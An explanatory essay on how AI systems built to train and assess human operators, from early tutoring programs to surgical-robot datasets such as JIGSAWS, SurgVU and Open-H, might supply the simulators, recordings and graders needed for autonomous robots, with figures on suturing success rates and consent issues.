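# AI that trains and assesses human operators as a route to full autonomy

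## How a system that teaches a job could learn to do it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help train operators, the people who run a system in real time. They include pilots, surgeons, air traffic controllers, and staff who run chemical plants or answer customers' calls. An AI tutor is software that watches a trainee's performance and gives feedback, instruction or the next exercise. Trainees do much of their practice on a training simulator, a model of the machine or workplace where mistakes do no damage.

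Building such a programme takes close study of the job, so an organisation that builds a good trainer for human operators may also end up with most of what it would need to replace them. The end point would be full autonomy, in which the system does the whole job, including handling the unexpected, with no person ready to take over.

A training programme can leave behind four things that would help a machine learn the job. The first is a simulator, where the machine can practise. The second is a set of recordings that show, moment by moment, what people did and in what circumstances; researchers hold such recordings of surgeons in training, for instance. The third is a grader, a model or person that scores how well someone performed a task, and a machine can practise against that score as a student does. The fourth is an examination, such as the one student air traffic controllers sit, which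 can also test a machine. All four may be in one building. *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems Using Machine Learning Agents*, by Källström, Granlund and Heintz, lists the parts of a system for training fighter pilots, including pilot stations, a logging system, tools for evaluating trainees, and computer-controlled aircraft to fly with or against.

To do the job itself, a machine still needs a policy, the part of an AI system that turns what it observes into the next action. An obvious place to look for one is inside the tutor.

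### What is inside a tutoring program

Since the 1970s, programmers have kept a tutoring program's subject matter separate from its rules for dealing with students, according to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a chapter on early work at Stanford University. *A Comprehensive Review of AI-based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) lists the usual parts of such a program as a model of expert performance in the subject, a model of what the individual student can and cannot do, a set of teaching rules, and an interface. The program compares the student's work with the expert model, updates the student model based on the differences, and uses the teaching rules to choose a hint or an exercise.

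Teaching and doing overlap in the expert model. The overlap was complete in a tutor for the programming language LISP, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University began in 1983. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes the program, which had rules of the form "if this is the goal, write that". One exercise asked for a function that takes a whole number, say 8, and returns the list of numbers from 1 to 8. As the student typed, the tutor used its rules to generate the correct next steps and compared each new symbol with them. It accepted correct symbols without comment. If a wrong symbol matched a rule for a common error, the student saw a message about that error. To mark the exercise this way, the program had to be able to write the function itself.

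But the researchers built the automatic programmer by hand before they built the tutor, so teaching did not produce the skill. The work was also slow. Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, cites estimates of 200 to 300 hours of skilled labour for each hour of instruction. Some tutors avoided part of that labour. A constraint-based tutor, as Aleven explains, holds only the requirements that every correct solution must meet, so it can mark work that it could not produce. Some rule-based tutors also checked certain steps without generating them. In Aleven's example, a student adding 1/6 and 3/8 may choose any common denominator, including 24, 48 or 624. The software gives the student's number to a rule, which only checks that it is a common multiple of 6 and 8.

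The medical tutor GUIDON was built from an existing expert program, MYCIN, which diagnosed infections using about 450 rules that its builders had worked out with physicians over four years. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) explains that MYCIN solved a case before the lesson began. The student then played the consultant, received a short description of the patient and asked for further facts, and GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. The team wrote about 200 rules for how to teach, and had expected to add nothing else, but these were not enough. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction* reports that MYCIN often requested tests in an arbitrary order, so a student who chose a different order was not necessarily wrong. MYCIN's rules also linked findings to diagnoses without the chain of causes in between, so GUIDON could not justify the rules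 to students. The team later built a new expert program, NEOMYCIN, with its reasoning laid out in a form that students could follow.

Tutors based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are closer to GUIDON because the underlying model can often do the exercise already. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for university programming courses in which much of the engineering goes into stopping the model from giving the answer. A separate program, which contains no language model, limits how much help the tutor can give each turn, on an eight-step scale from encouragement to a complete working solution. Other components then check the reply and remove code that exceeds the limit. For exercises like these, the tutor is a sign that the model could do the work before it was used to teach it.

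Training a model further as a tutor does not seem to help it do the job either. *MathTutorBench* (2025) found that specialising a language model for teaching made it worse at solving problems. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, trace the conflict to the two goals. A model trained to be correct tends to give the student the full answer, whereas a good tutor often holds it back and asks a guiding question. Some developers train tutors on simulated students, as in 14 of the 88 studies in that survey, but this yields a policy for choosing what to say to a learner, not for doing a job such as landing an aircraft. If a training programme does lead to autonomy, the more likely source is the material that collects around the tutor.

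### Learning from recordings

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions recorded from people doing the task. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the developer has a set of pairs, each consisting of a situation and what the person did in it. Training adjusts the policy to make this number, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

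Here π is the policy, D is the set of recordings, s is a situation in them and a is the action the person took. π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to that action in that situation. The negative logarithm makes the penalty larger when this probability is lower, and 𝔼 averages the penalty over all the recorded pairs of situation and action. With natural logarithms, a policy that gave the surgeon's actual next movement a probability of 0.9 would get a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 would get about 4.6. The penalty does not depend on whether the operation went well.

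The weakness of the method appears once the policy starts to act. A small error takes it into a situation slightly different from any in the recordings, where its next choice is a little worse. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how these deviations compound until the policy has left the expert's path altogether. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, gives an upper limit on how much worse an imitator can perform than the expert. This limit grows with the error per decision and with the square of the number of decisions. At the study's rate of 20 decisions a second, a ten-minute drive contains 12,000 decisions, and doubling the length of the drive quadruples the limit. The limit is a worst case, not a forecast, but it shows why a policy with a low error on recorded data can still perform badly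 when it acts.

Recordings from training may be better than recordings of experts for learning how to recover from mistakes. Experts seldom get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. Trainees drift off course, and they or their instructors correct the drift. But a policy trained on everything will copy the mistakes along with the recoveries unless someone has labeled which is which.

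### Practice in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, without examples, to increase a numerical score called the reward. As Källström and colleagues describe it, the policy observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, the surroundings move to a new state and return a reward, and training makes actions that led to high reward more frequent. Training aims to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. The policy also has to try some actions that look worse, because otherwise training would never reveal that one of them is better.

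This takes a lot of practice. Källström and colleagues write that advanced behaviour in air combat takes many thousands of simulated missions to learn. Microsoft wrote in a 2019 blog post on industrial control that many video games require hundreds of millions of tries, and that running real machinery for millions of cycles would be very expensive. It proposed using engineering simulators instead, partly because they can also reproduce sensor and valve failures.

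A simulator built for people may need changes before a policy can train in it. Trainees need it to run in real time, but at that speed a million one-hour missions would take more than a century, unless the developers could run the software faster or run many copies at once. The policy also needs a reward, which the grader could supply.

### Why a grader helps, and where it stops helping

Checking work is often easier than doing it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that, for language models, solving a multi-step problem requires finding a coherent sequence of steps, while checking a solution only requires inspecting the sequence given. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Small language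 models learned to distinguish correct cycles from incorrect ones accurately, but could not produce a single correct cycle. Similarly, software can score a landing from the speed and position at touchdown without being able to land. An AI system's accuracy as a grader is therefore poor evidence that it could do the job.

It can still improve a performer that succeeds some of the time. Suppose that a policy's attempts succeed 30% of the time, and that the grader accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are good, and the grader accepts 27 of them. The other 70 are bad, and it accepts 7. So 34 attempts get through, and the share of good ones among them is

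$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 79\%$$

A developer can use the accepted attempts directly, which takes about three tries for each one, or treat them as recordings and train the policy to imitate them. If the policy then succeeded 79% of the time, a second pass through the same grader would raise the share of good attempts among those accepted to 97%. Real gains are likely to be smaller because the seven bad attempts that were accepted contain errors the grader doesn't detect, and a policy that imitates them will make those errors more often.

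The policy also needs some initial ability. If only 1% of its attempts succeeded, 8% of the attempts the same grader accepted would be good.

The result depends on how many bad attempts the grader lets through. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked 1,860 steps of proofs that AI models had written for competition problems, and 29 models were then tested as graders of the same steps. The weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct. The scores of one of them, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the wrong ones. Those rates would raise the 30% in the calculation above to only 32%. Newer models have since overtaken all of those in the test, but a grader that approves almost everything is a danger however new it is. Judging also does not always have an advantage over doing. *The Future of Facts*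 (2026) cites a test on factual questions that found no such advantage, and work in which the advantage proved fragile when the checker was imperfect.

A more basic condition is that someone must be able to discard the bad attempts. A programmer can delete a draft and a simulator can restart after a crash, but a surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel cannot undo the cut. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failed physical attempt may damage an object or leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. If the policy in the example operated on a real patient, it would make one attempt with a 30% chance of success, and the 79% figure would not apply. A grader could screen plans before anyone carried them out, but it would then have to predict what each plan would do, which is what a simulator is for. In physical work, the grader is therefore most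 useful inside the simulator, during training.

The examination for human trainees could also be used to test a machine. Developers often test a policy trained by imitation by comparing its choices with recorded choices that were not part of its training. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* warns that a good result on this comparison does not establish that the policy can drive; for that, it must drive and deal with the results of its own actions. A practical examination on a simulator tests this, and the training school has already written the scenarios and set the pass mark. But the school designed the examination for people, so it leaves out abilities that examiners can take for granted in a human candidate, such as noticing a smell of smoke or asking a colleague to repeat a garbled sentence. A machine could pass without having those abilities.

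### What the training leaves out

A policy trained in a simulator or on a practice model may perform worse on the real system, a loss known as the transfer gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes it as a large number of smaller gaps, each caused by a physical process that the simulator fails to reproduce accurately. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) cites performance drops as high as 24–30% for robots that rely on cameras, and attributes them to differences in contact between objects, in appearance and in how the surroundings change. Developers can partly reduce the gap by randomly varying the simulator's physics and imagery during training, so that the policy does not come to depend on one version, or by mixing in data from the real system. With images of high enough quality, some policies have transferred without further training.

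Simulators made for teaching people can cause problems when used to train a policy. A student pilot already knows from experience how weight, wind and glare behave, and can still learn from a simulator that gets some of them wrong. A policy has only the simulator to learn from, so it may come to rely on a software quirk that instructors never noticed because no human trainee would have thought to exploit it.

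Rare events are even harder to learn. If an emergency occurs once in a million flights, a collection of 10,000 recorded flights has about a 1% chance of containing an example. Instructors therefore script emergencies in the simulator, and a policy can practise on those scripts too, but they cover only what somebody thought of. Rarity also makes safety difficult to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million flights, a tester would need about three million consecutive flights without a failure.

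The law is another obstacle to replacing the operator. A person who completes a course receives a licence and, with it, a personal responsibility that courts and employers know how to enforce, while a machine that passes the same examination receives neither. Aviation authorities license pilots and certify aircraft under separate rules, and medicine similarly distinguishes between the surgeon and the surgical device. A manufacturer would have to persuade a regulator to certify equipment for decisions that a licensed person used to make, and someone would have to accept liability for the outcome. The simulator, the recordings and the grades might serve as evidence in that process, but they do not settle who is liable when the system fails.

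### Between assistance and full autonomy

Few jobs pass from a person to a machine in one step. Gao and colleagues define autonomy by how much the task, recovery from failures and continued operation depend on human help, so autonomy is a matter of degree. As it increases, the machine takes over more of the work and handles more of the problems. At the higher levels, the operator becomes an overseer, who supervises the automated system and must step in when it fails.

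| Level | Who does the work | Who handles the unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | A person, with advice or warnings from the system | The same person |
| Shared control | The system does some parts, a person the rest | The same person |
| Supervised automation | The system, while an overseer watches throughout | The overseer, at any moment |
| Automation with a person on call | The system, while the overseer may attend to other things | The overseer, when the system asks for help |
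| Full autonomy | The system | The system |

The best-known scale of this kind, published by the engineering society SAE International for road vehicles, runs from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, and at level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4 the car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city or fair weather, and level 5 removes those limits. Full autonomy in the sense of the table begins at level 4, because a system that works only in certain places can still do the whole job there without human help.

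An AI tutor is closest to the first row of the table, since it advises a person who does the work. Recordings and simulator practice can move a system through many of the later rows, because most working hours are routine and these sources contain plenty of routine work. The last row is harder to reach because even rare failures can make an overseer necessary. If a machine completes 99 tasks in 100 unaided, but nobody can tell in advance which one will need help and the machine cannot reliably call for it in time, an overseer has to be ready during all of them, and the employer still pays for a skilled person in the room.

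## Recordings of surgeons in training and robots that suture

Robotic surgery is unusually easy to record. With Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements. The robot has to measure each movement to copy it, so it can supply both kinds of data that imitation learning needs: video of what the surgeon saw, and kinematics, the recorded positions and movements of the instruments.

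Some recordings of surgeons practising have since helped to train robots that handle a needle autonomously, but these recordings account for only a small part of what such robots can now do. Most of the training data came from real operations or from demonstrations that researchers recorded for the robots.

### JIGSAWS and its three hours of exercises

Much of the early work used JIGSAWS, the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set, which Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive published in 2014. Eight surgeons with different amounts of experience used a da Vinci to do three standard training exercises on a bench, five times each. They stitched a cut in artificial tissue, tied knots around a flexible tube, and passed a needle through small metal hoops. The published set has 103 attempts and lasts a little over three hours.

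*Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (Hu, Ranne and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that pairs video of robotic suturing with 76 measurements taken 30 times a second. These cover the position, orientation, speed and grip of both hand controls and both instruments. Annotators divided the attempts into gestures, such as pushing the needle through the tissue. A surgeon scored each attempt from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including respect for tissue and the quality of the finished work.

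JIGSAWS was meant to help software recognise gestures and judge skill, and it became the usual test for both. *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review from 2023, covered 50 studies, 21 of which used JIGSAWS. Hu and colleagues still relied on it in 2026 for software that scores suturing as the surgeon works.

A recording that pairs the camera's view with the instruments' movements can also train a policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020), a review, discusses JIGSAWS in its section on robots that learn from surgeons' demonstrations. In *Motion2Vec*, Tanwani, Sermanet and colleagues (2020) tried to train such a policy on the suturing videos. They trained one network to turn each video frame into a short list of numbers, so that frames from the same gesture got similar lists. A second network then learned by behavioural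 cloning to predict from those numbers where the instruments should be.

The predicted position was off by an average of 0.94 centimetres on recordings held back for testing. The exercise requires the needle to enter at a marked dot, so an error of that size would spoil the stitch. The test was also fairly easy, because the same eight surgeons appeared in the training data. The system copied only the movements of the instruments and did not model the contact between needle and tissue.

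JIGSAWS was too small and too uniform to help robots progress much further. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention* notes that suturing attempts last only about a minute and a half and all follow the same standard sequence, and that the camera never moves.

A developer who wanted to copy only the best surgeons would also have had trouble picking them out. JIGSAWS classes each surgeon as a novice, intermediate or expert by hours of experience with the robot. *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) found these classes to be a poor guide to performance. On a scale from 6 to 30, the experts averaged 16.3 for suturing, the novices 17.5 and the intermediates 25.1. The experts also scored lowest in needle passing. The dataset covers only eight people, so this may reflect who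 happened to take part. But a policy trained on the "expert" sutures would have copied some of the weaker work in the set.

The scores could be used to grade a robot as well as a student. But much of the software that rates skill from kinematics relies on the movements of the surgeon's hands, and a robot working alone has no hands at the controls. Hendricks and colleagues therefore looked for signs of skill in the movements of the instruments alone, and found some. The developers of the newer robots described below instead trained their policies by imitation and judged them by whether they completed the task.

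JIGSAWS remained the main benchmark for surgical manipulation for more than a decade despite its small size, according to *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Researchers had few alternatives because surgical robots are proprietary, which makes their kinematics hard to record, and recording in a hospital also requires satisfying safety rules, ethics boards and patient privacy law.

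### SurgVU: practice on pig tissue

Intuitive later published SurgVU, a much larger set of recordings. *Surgical Visual Understanding (SurgVU) Dataset* (Zia, Berniker and colleagues, 2026) describes over 840 hours of video from 155 training sessions that the company hosted. According to the company's report on its research competitions, *Intuitive Surgical SurgToolLoc and SurgVU Challenges Results* (Zia, Berniker and colleagues, 2026), trainees and some experts operated the console. They practised dissecting, suturing and cauterising on anaesthetised live pigs or on organs taken from pigs.

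SurgVU is closer to a by-product of training than JIGSAWS, which was made for research. Intuitive released SurgVU mainly for work on software that recognises instruments and the steps of an operation, and it has labels for both. It shows trainees' movements on video but doesn't include kinematics, the numerical record of those movements, even though the robot measures them.

### How SurgVIL recovers movement from video

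In August 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and the chip maker Nvidia published *SurgVIL*, which describes a way to estimate the missing numbers. They wanted policies trained on practice materials to work better on real tissue. A policy trained on a clean practice pad often fails when the background is wet, red and uneven. Surgical video shows many such backgrounds, so the team combined it with exact laboratory recordings.

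They worked on two tasks for the robot, picking up a suturing needle and cutting a clipped duct or artery, a step in removing a gallbladder. For the needle task, people steered the robot through 1,000 pick-ups from a practice pad while it recorded video and kinematics. The team also collected 500 video clips of surgeons picking up needles, mainly from SurgVU and from SAR-RARP50, a set of recordings of real prostate operations. For the cutting task, they had 700 demonstrations on a model gallbladder and 700 clips from ImitateCholec, an earlier set of recordings made to train robots.

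The software turns each clip into action labels in four steps:

1. A network marks the pixels in each frame that belong to the instrument.
2. The software draws a three-dimensional computer model of the instrument at an estimated position and angle, compares the drawing with the frame, and adjusts the estimate to make the two match.
3. It corrects the estimated distance from the camera, which is hard to judge from a single image. The correction multiplies the distance by one constant and adds another. The team worked out both constants from simulated images, for which they knew the true distances.
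4. It compares each position with the one before. The differences show how far the instrument moved and how much it turned, and these, together with the angle of its jaws, become the action label.

In the second step, the software tries to make the following number as small as possible for each frame t:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = 0.5\,(1-\mathrm{SSIM}_t) + \mathrm{Dice}_t + 0.05\,\rho(\xi_t-\xi_{t-1})$$

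SSIM measures how similar the drawing and the frame look, and equals 1 when they are identical. Dice is a penalty that grows as the instrument's outlines in the drawing and the frame overlap less. ξ is the instrument's movement since the previous frame, and ρ measures how much that movement has changed. The last term discourages jerky paths, because a real instrument seldom jumps from one frame to the next.

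The team checked the method on recordings with known positions. Its estimates were off by an average of 6.3 millimetres and about 4 degrees for the needle holder, and 9.5 millimetres and 7 degrees for the scissors. These are large errors for surgery, but the labels record changes in position, so an error that stays the same from frame to frame cancels out. In training, mistakes on the clips also counted half as much as mistakes on the exact laboratory recordings.

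### What the video added

Chen and colleagues trained three policies with and without the clips. ACT learns from scratch, π0 has already learned general robot tasks, and GR00T-H has already learned from a large collection of surgical recordings. Each version made 20 attempts in each setting. The tissue tests used animal tissue outside the body. An attempt failed if it took more than 40 seconds or if the robot seemed likely to damage the tissue.

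The table gives the share of successful attempts, averaged over the policies. The needle figures include versions of each policy that also received the needle's starting position.

| Task and setting | Laboratory recordings only | With surgical video added |
|---|---|---|
| Needle, practice pad | 82% | 80% |
| Needle, pig liver and gallbladder | 21% | 50% |
| Needle, chicken breast with fake blood | 14% | 28% |
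| Cutting, model gallbladder | 70% | 73% |
| Cutting, real gallbladder | 12% | 53% |
| Cutting, real gallbladder with unusual or partly covered anatomy | 17% | 40% |

The clips made little difference on the practice materials but a large difference on tissue. Without them, policies often reached to the wrong place or depth, or toward the wrong tube. The best version on pig tissue, GR00T-H with the needle's starting position, succeeded 14 times out of 20.

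Results based on 20 attempts are imprecise. Ten successes out of 20, for example, are compatible with a true success rate of about 27% to 73%. The averages in the table are more precise because each is based on 60 or 120 attempts, but all the attempts used one model of robot in one laboratory.

To check whether the improvement came from more data alone, the team doubled the number of practice-pad demonstrations instead of adding clips. Success on pig tissue fell from 18% to 8%, apparently because the policies became more specialised to the pad.

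Most of the gain seems to come from the estimated movements used as action labels, rather than from the images of real tissue alone. The team tested this by training on the same clips with every action label set to zero. Across the two kinds of tissue, the average success rate was 14% with no clips, 17% with clips and zero labels, and 31% with clips and estimated labels.

This comparison may somewhat exaggerate their value, however. A label of zero means that the instrument stayed still, so policies trained this way were in effect learning not to move when shown real tissue. This could have cancelled some of the benefit of the images. A version trained on the images without any action labels would have been a fairer comparison.

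The needle result is the clearest link in this field between surgeons' training and a robot's ability, but the link is narrow. The team used 500 short clips, some from SurgVU's 840 hours and the rest from the prostate operations. They do not report how many came from each, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the trainees. The clips used for the cutting result came from recordings made for robots, not from surgical training.

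### Open-H and a robot that completes some sutures

GR00T-H came out of a larger project that Nelson and colleagues published in April 2026. Their collection, Open-H-Embodiment (Open-H), combines 119 sets of recordings from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. It has 780 hours of video, nearly all with kinematics. The largest earlier public set from a single surgical robot, ImitateCholec, had about 20 hours.

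Real operations on patients make up 499 of the 780 hours, or 64%. Practice materials and models account for 119 hours, computer simulation for 84, tissue outside the body for 75 and live animals for 3. CMR Surgical of Cambridge, England, which makes a surgical robot called Versius, contributed 489 of the 499 hours of real operations. Its recordings show prostate, gallbladder and hernia operations and hysterectomies.

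To make GR00T-H, the team started with a general-purpose Nvidia model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. They trained it further on 601 hours of surgical recordings from Open-H. They limited CMR's recordings to a fifth of the training steps, so that one robot and a few kinds of operation would not dominate. Before each test, they trained the model one last time on a small set of demonstrations of the task being tested.

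The main test was a complete suture on a silicone pad. The robot had to pick up the needle, pass it from one instrument to the other, push it through the pad, pull it out and tie a knot. The final training for this test used about six hours of demonstrations from SutureBot, a benchmark for autonomous suturing. GR00T-H completed the first two stages in all 20 attempts, pushed the needle through the pad in 12 and finished the suture in 5. The three other policies tested, including ACT and the original Nvidia model, finished no sutures.

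Five out of 20 is 25%, with a plausible range of about 9% to 49%. ACT may have been at a disadvantage. Since its original tests, the instruments had worn and the team had replaced some cameras, and it did worse than in earlier published results. Nelson and colleagues take GR00T-H's better performance under the same conditions as a sign that varied training data makes a policy less sensitive to such changes.

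The surgical recordings also meant that the robot needed fewer new demonstrations. With about two hours of SutureBot data, GR00T-H had an average success rate of 47% across the separate suturing tasks, about the same as ACT. With all six hours, it reached 73%, compared with 50% for ACT and 37% for the original Nvidia model.

The team then tried GR00T-H on pork belly with the skin on. They divided a suture into 29 steps and tested each step separately ten times. The average success rate was 64%, but this varied widely by step. The robot succeeded in all ten attempts at picking up the needle and at each of the three knot-tying steps. It opened the wound in only four of ten attempts, and the two thread-cutting steps succeeded two and three times.

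The steps were tested separately, so the 64% is not GR00T-H's success rate for a whole suture on pork. If the steps were independent and the robot could not retry, the two cutting steps alone would limit complete sutures to about 6% of attempts.

Nelson and colleagues write that these results are well below what reliable autonomous surgery would need. They have not tested the policy on live tissue, which bleeds and moves. The policy also has no way to detect or respond to torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves. A surgeon would have to watch throughout and be ready to take over.

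The team also used Open-H to train a simulator, a video model that takes one image and a series of instrument movements and generates the frames that should follow. Half of its training used CMR's recordings of operations. It can generate several seconds of video by using its last frame as the next starting point. The results stay close to the real video for practice materials but are less accurate for tissue. So far the team has measured only how closely the images match, not whether the instruments and tissue interact in a physically plausible way.

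An earlier simulator of the same kind, built for one type of robot, had already helped to develop GR00T-H. A second model classified each step in the simulator's videos as a success or failure, which let the team discard weak versions of GR00T-H before using a real robot. In this project, both the simulator and the grader came from work on autonomy rather than from surgical training.

### How much of the progress came from training

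Recordings of surgeons in training account for an unknown share of SurgVIL's improvement in picking up needles, and very little of GR00T-H's ability to suture. Open-H's inventory does not include JIGSAWS or SurgVU, so the robot that completed five sutures did not learn from either.

Operations on patients make up most of Open-H's hours but, because of the limit on CMR's recordings, only about a quarter of GR00T-H's training mixture. The largest share, 35%, came from recordings that Johns Hopkins made in the laboratory with a research version of the da Vinci.

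Surgical education did contribute exercises. About 25 hours of Open-H, or 3%, consist of standard skill tests such as moving small blocks between pegs, and the team used the peg exercise to test GR00T-H on CMR's robot. The people recorded doing these exercises were not necessarily trainees, since Nelson and colleagues note that the operators in Open-H range from expert surgeons to machine-learning researchers.

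The gallbladder work at Johns Hopkins shows that a robot can learn from people who are not surgeons. SRT-H, a system described in 2025, used imitation learning to carry out part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs without a surgeon at the controls. The demonstrations it learned from became ImitateCholec, the dataset that SurgVIL later used for cutting. Weerasinghe, Roodabeh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIDAS* that two research assistants with no clinical role performed the clipping and cutting for research on imitation learning.

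A small number of purpose-made demonstrations can be enough to teach a robot a simple task. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 160 demonstrations to teach a robot arm to assist with suturing by grabbing the thread after each stitch, pulling it and letting go. In a live trial with a surgeon, the best policy completed 92% of stitches. The surgeon still did the sewing, so the suturing was not autonomous.

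Purpose-made recordings have practical advantages over recordings from a training course, which contain whatever the students happened to do. Researchers who make their own can choose the task, put cameras on the instruments, repeat a movement hundreds of times and save the exact kinematics.

There are still reasons to expect training recordings to become more useful. Nelson and colleagues say that Open-H consists mostly of successful attempts, and that surgical simulators also need to learn from failures. Trainees can supply failures without harming patients because they practise on models and pig tissue. Their practice sessions also involve no patient records, which are one obstacle to sharing hospital data.

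SurgVIL also makes old training videos more valuable, because developers can now learn something from them without the kinematics. However, SurgVIL tested only two short tasks, and it warns that longer procedures may require other methods.

### What the companies tell surgeons about their recordings

Most of these surgeons were recorded on equipment that a manufacturer controls. The two companies have published more about the recordings' value to research than about the surgeons' consent.

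According to Intuitive's description of SurgVU, trainees and experts performed the exercises, and the instrument labels came from the robot's own data. Intuitive proposes using the recordings to guide surgeons during operations, recognise the steps of a procedure, measure performance and link video to language. It does not list training a robot to operate, but it calls the list "by no means" exhaustive and mentions robotics as a field that could benefit. Anyone can download the videos. The paper does not mention whether the surgeons consented to publication or what the company told them about later uses, though the courses' enrolment forms may have covered this.

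CMR's contribution had a more explicit purpose. Its employees co-wrote the Open-H paper, which presents the collection as a step towards autonomous medical robots. The paper reports that recordings of operations on Versius helped to train a robot policy. It discusses ethics boards and patient privacy as obstacles to collecting such data, but does not report what the surgeons at the consoles knew or agreed to. Under the collection's Creative Commons licence, anyone who gives credit can reuse it, including for commercial products.

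Patients' consent and surgeons' consent protect different interests. A patient may worry about being identified or about medical details becoming public. A surgeon may have no such privacy concerns but still not want to help train a machine to do the same work. Removing names from a video addresses only the privacy concerns.

Consent to share video now also covers more than it used to. SurgVIL estimates the movements in Intuitive's SurgVU videos to within about six millimetres, well enough to improve a robot's performance. Intuitive released SurgVU without kinematics, so a trainee might reasonably have thought at the time that the public could see the exercise but not extract the movements.

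Researchers outside the manufacturers can also record a surgeon's movements. Weerasinghe and colleagues recorded residents (doctors in specialist training) at a robotic surgery course at the University of Virginia. They had no access to the da Vinci's internal data, so they attached position sensors to the hand controls, mounted a depth camera above the console and put pressure sensors on the pedals. They publicly released about three and a half hours of annotated recordings of suturing on models that contained pig tissue.

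The course had 40 participants, and in a survey afterwards 80% disagreed that the sensors had made their performance worse. The team said it aimed to support research on recognising gestures and on software that assists surgeons. The recordings could also be used for imitation learning, because they combine video with hand movements, and the team had already shown on another robot that such sensors can closely approximate the movements of the instruments.

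## An AI tutor for brain surgery that does not operate

Researchers at McGill University in Montreal have also built AI systems from recordings of surgeons, but to teach students rather than train a robot. The Virtual Operative Assistant and the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS) coach people learning to remove a simulated brain tumour, but neither system can remove the tumour itself.

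However, both produce a skill score, which a developer could try to use as the reward for training a policy to perform surgery. The trials give some reason to expect problems with this, because students who practised against one of these scores improved on what it measured but fell behind untutored students on some things it left out.

### What the simulator records

Both tutors run on NeuroVR, a virtual reality simulator sold by CAE Healthcare. The student looks through a binocular eyepiece and holds two handles that push back when an instrument meets tissue. The dominant hand controls an ultrasonic aspirator, which breaks up the tumour and sucks it away. The other hand controls bipolar forceps, which lift tissue and seal bleeding vessels. The student performs a subpial resection, which involves lifting the pia, a thin membrane covering the brain, and removing the tumour beneath it while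 sparing the surrounding healthy tissue and vessels. Students get five minutes for a simplified practice version and 13 minutes for a realistic one.

The simulator saves 54 variables 50 times a second, including each instrument's position and the tumour's size (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023, *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*). The researchers use these to calculate the force on each instrument, the distance between the two tips, the blood lost, and the amounts of tumour and healthy tissue removed. An instructor watching the screen can judge some of this by eye, but not how hard the student is pressing.

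### From a recording to a correction

Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues (2020), in *The Virtual Operative Assistant*, describe the older tutor. They recorded 28 skilled people (neurosurgeons, fellows and senior residents) and 22 novices (junior residents and medical students), and calculated 270 measures of each performance. An algorithm then added and removed measures until it found a small set that separated the two groups well. Four were left. A support vector machine, a model that here draws a straight boundary between two groups, combined them into one number:

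$$f = b - 1.49\,d - 0.60\,F - 0.51\,B - 0.27\,a$$

Here d is the average distance between the instrument tips, F is the greatest force applied with the forceps, B is the rate of bleeding and a is the average acceleration of the forceps. Each is in standard deviations above or below the average of the people recorded, and b is a constant. If f is positive, the software classifies the person as skilled.

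The team tested the model on each person after training it on all the others. It classified 92% of them correctly, including all 28 skilled people, but it also classified four of the 22 novices as skilled. With 270 candidate measures and only 50 people, some measures may have separated the groups partly by luck, so accuracy on new people could be lower.

When the measures are added up, a good result on one can hide a bad result on another. Keeping the tips one standard deviation closer than average adds 1.49 to the total, more than the 1.20 lost by pressing two standard deviations too hard. The tutor therefore also marks each measure separately. After each attempt, the student sees a red or green zone for each measure, hears spoken advice and can watch a video of a skilled surgeon. Students must pass on force and bleeding before they move on to distance and acceleration. The model gave distance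 the most weight, but the neurosurgeons the team consulted wanted safety taught first.

ICEMS gives its advice during the operation. In *Continuous monitoring of surgical bimanual expertise using deep neural networks*, Yilmaz, Winkler-Schwartz and colleagues (2022) collected more than 700 minutes of simulated surgery from 14 neurosurgeons and 12 medical students. They used 16 measures, taken five times a second, to train a neural network that takes earlier moments into account. They labelled every moment of a neurosurgeon's work 1 and every moment of a student's −1, however well the operation was going at the time. The network learned to estimate this label, so its score reflects how closely a stretch of work resembles a neurosurgeon's rather than a student's.

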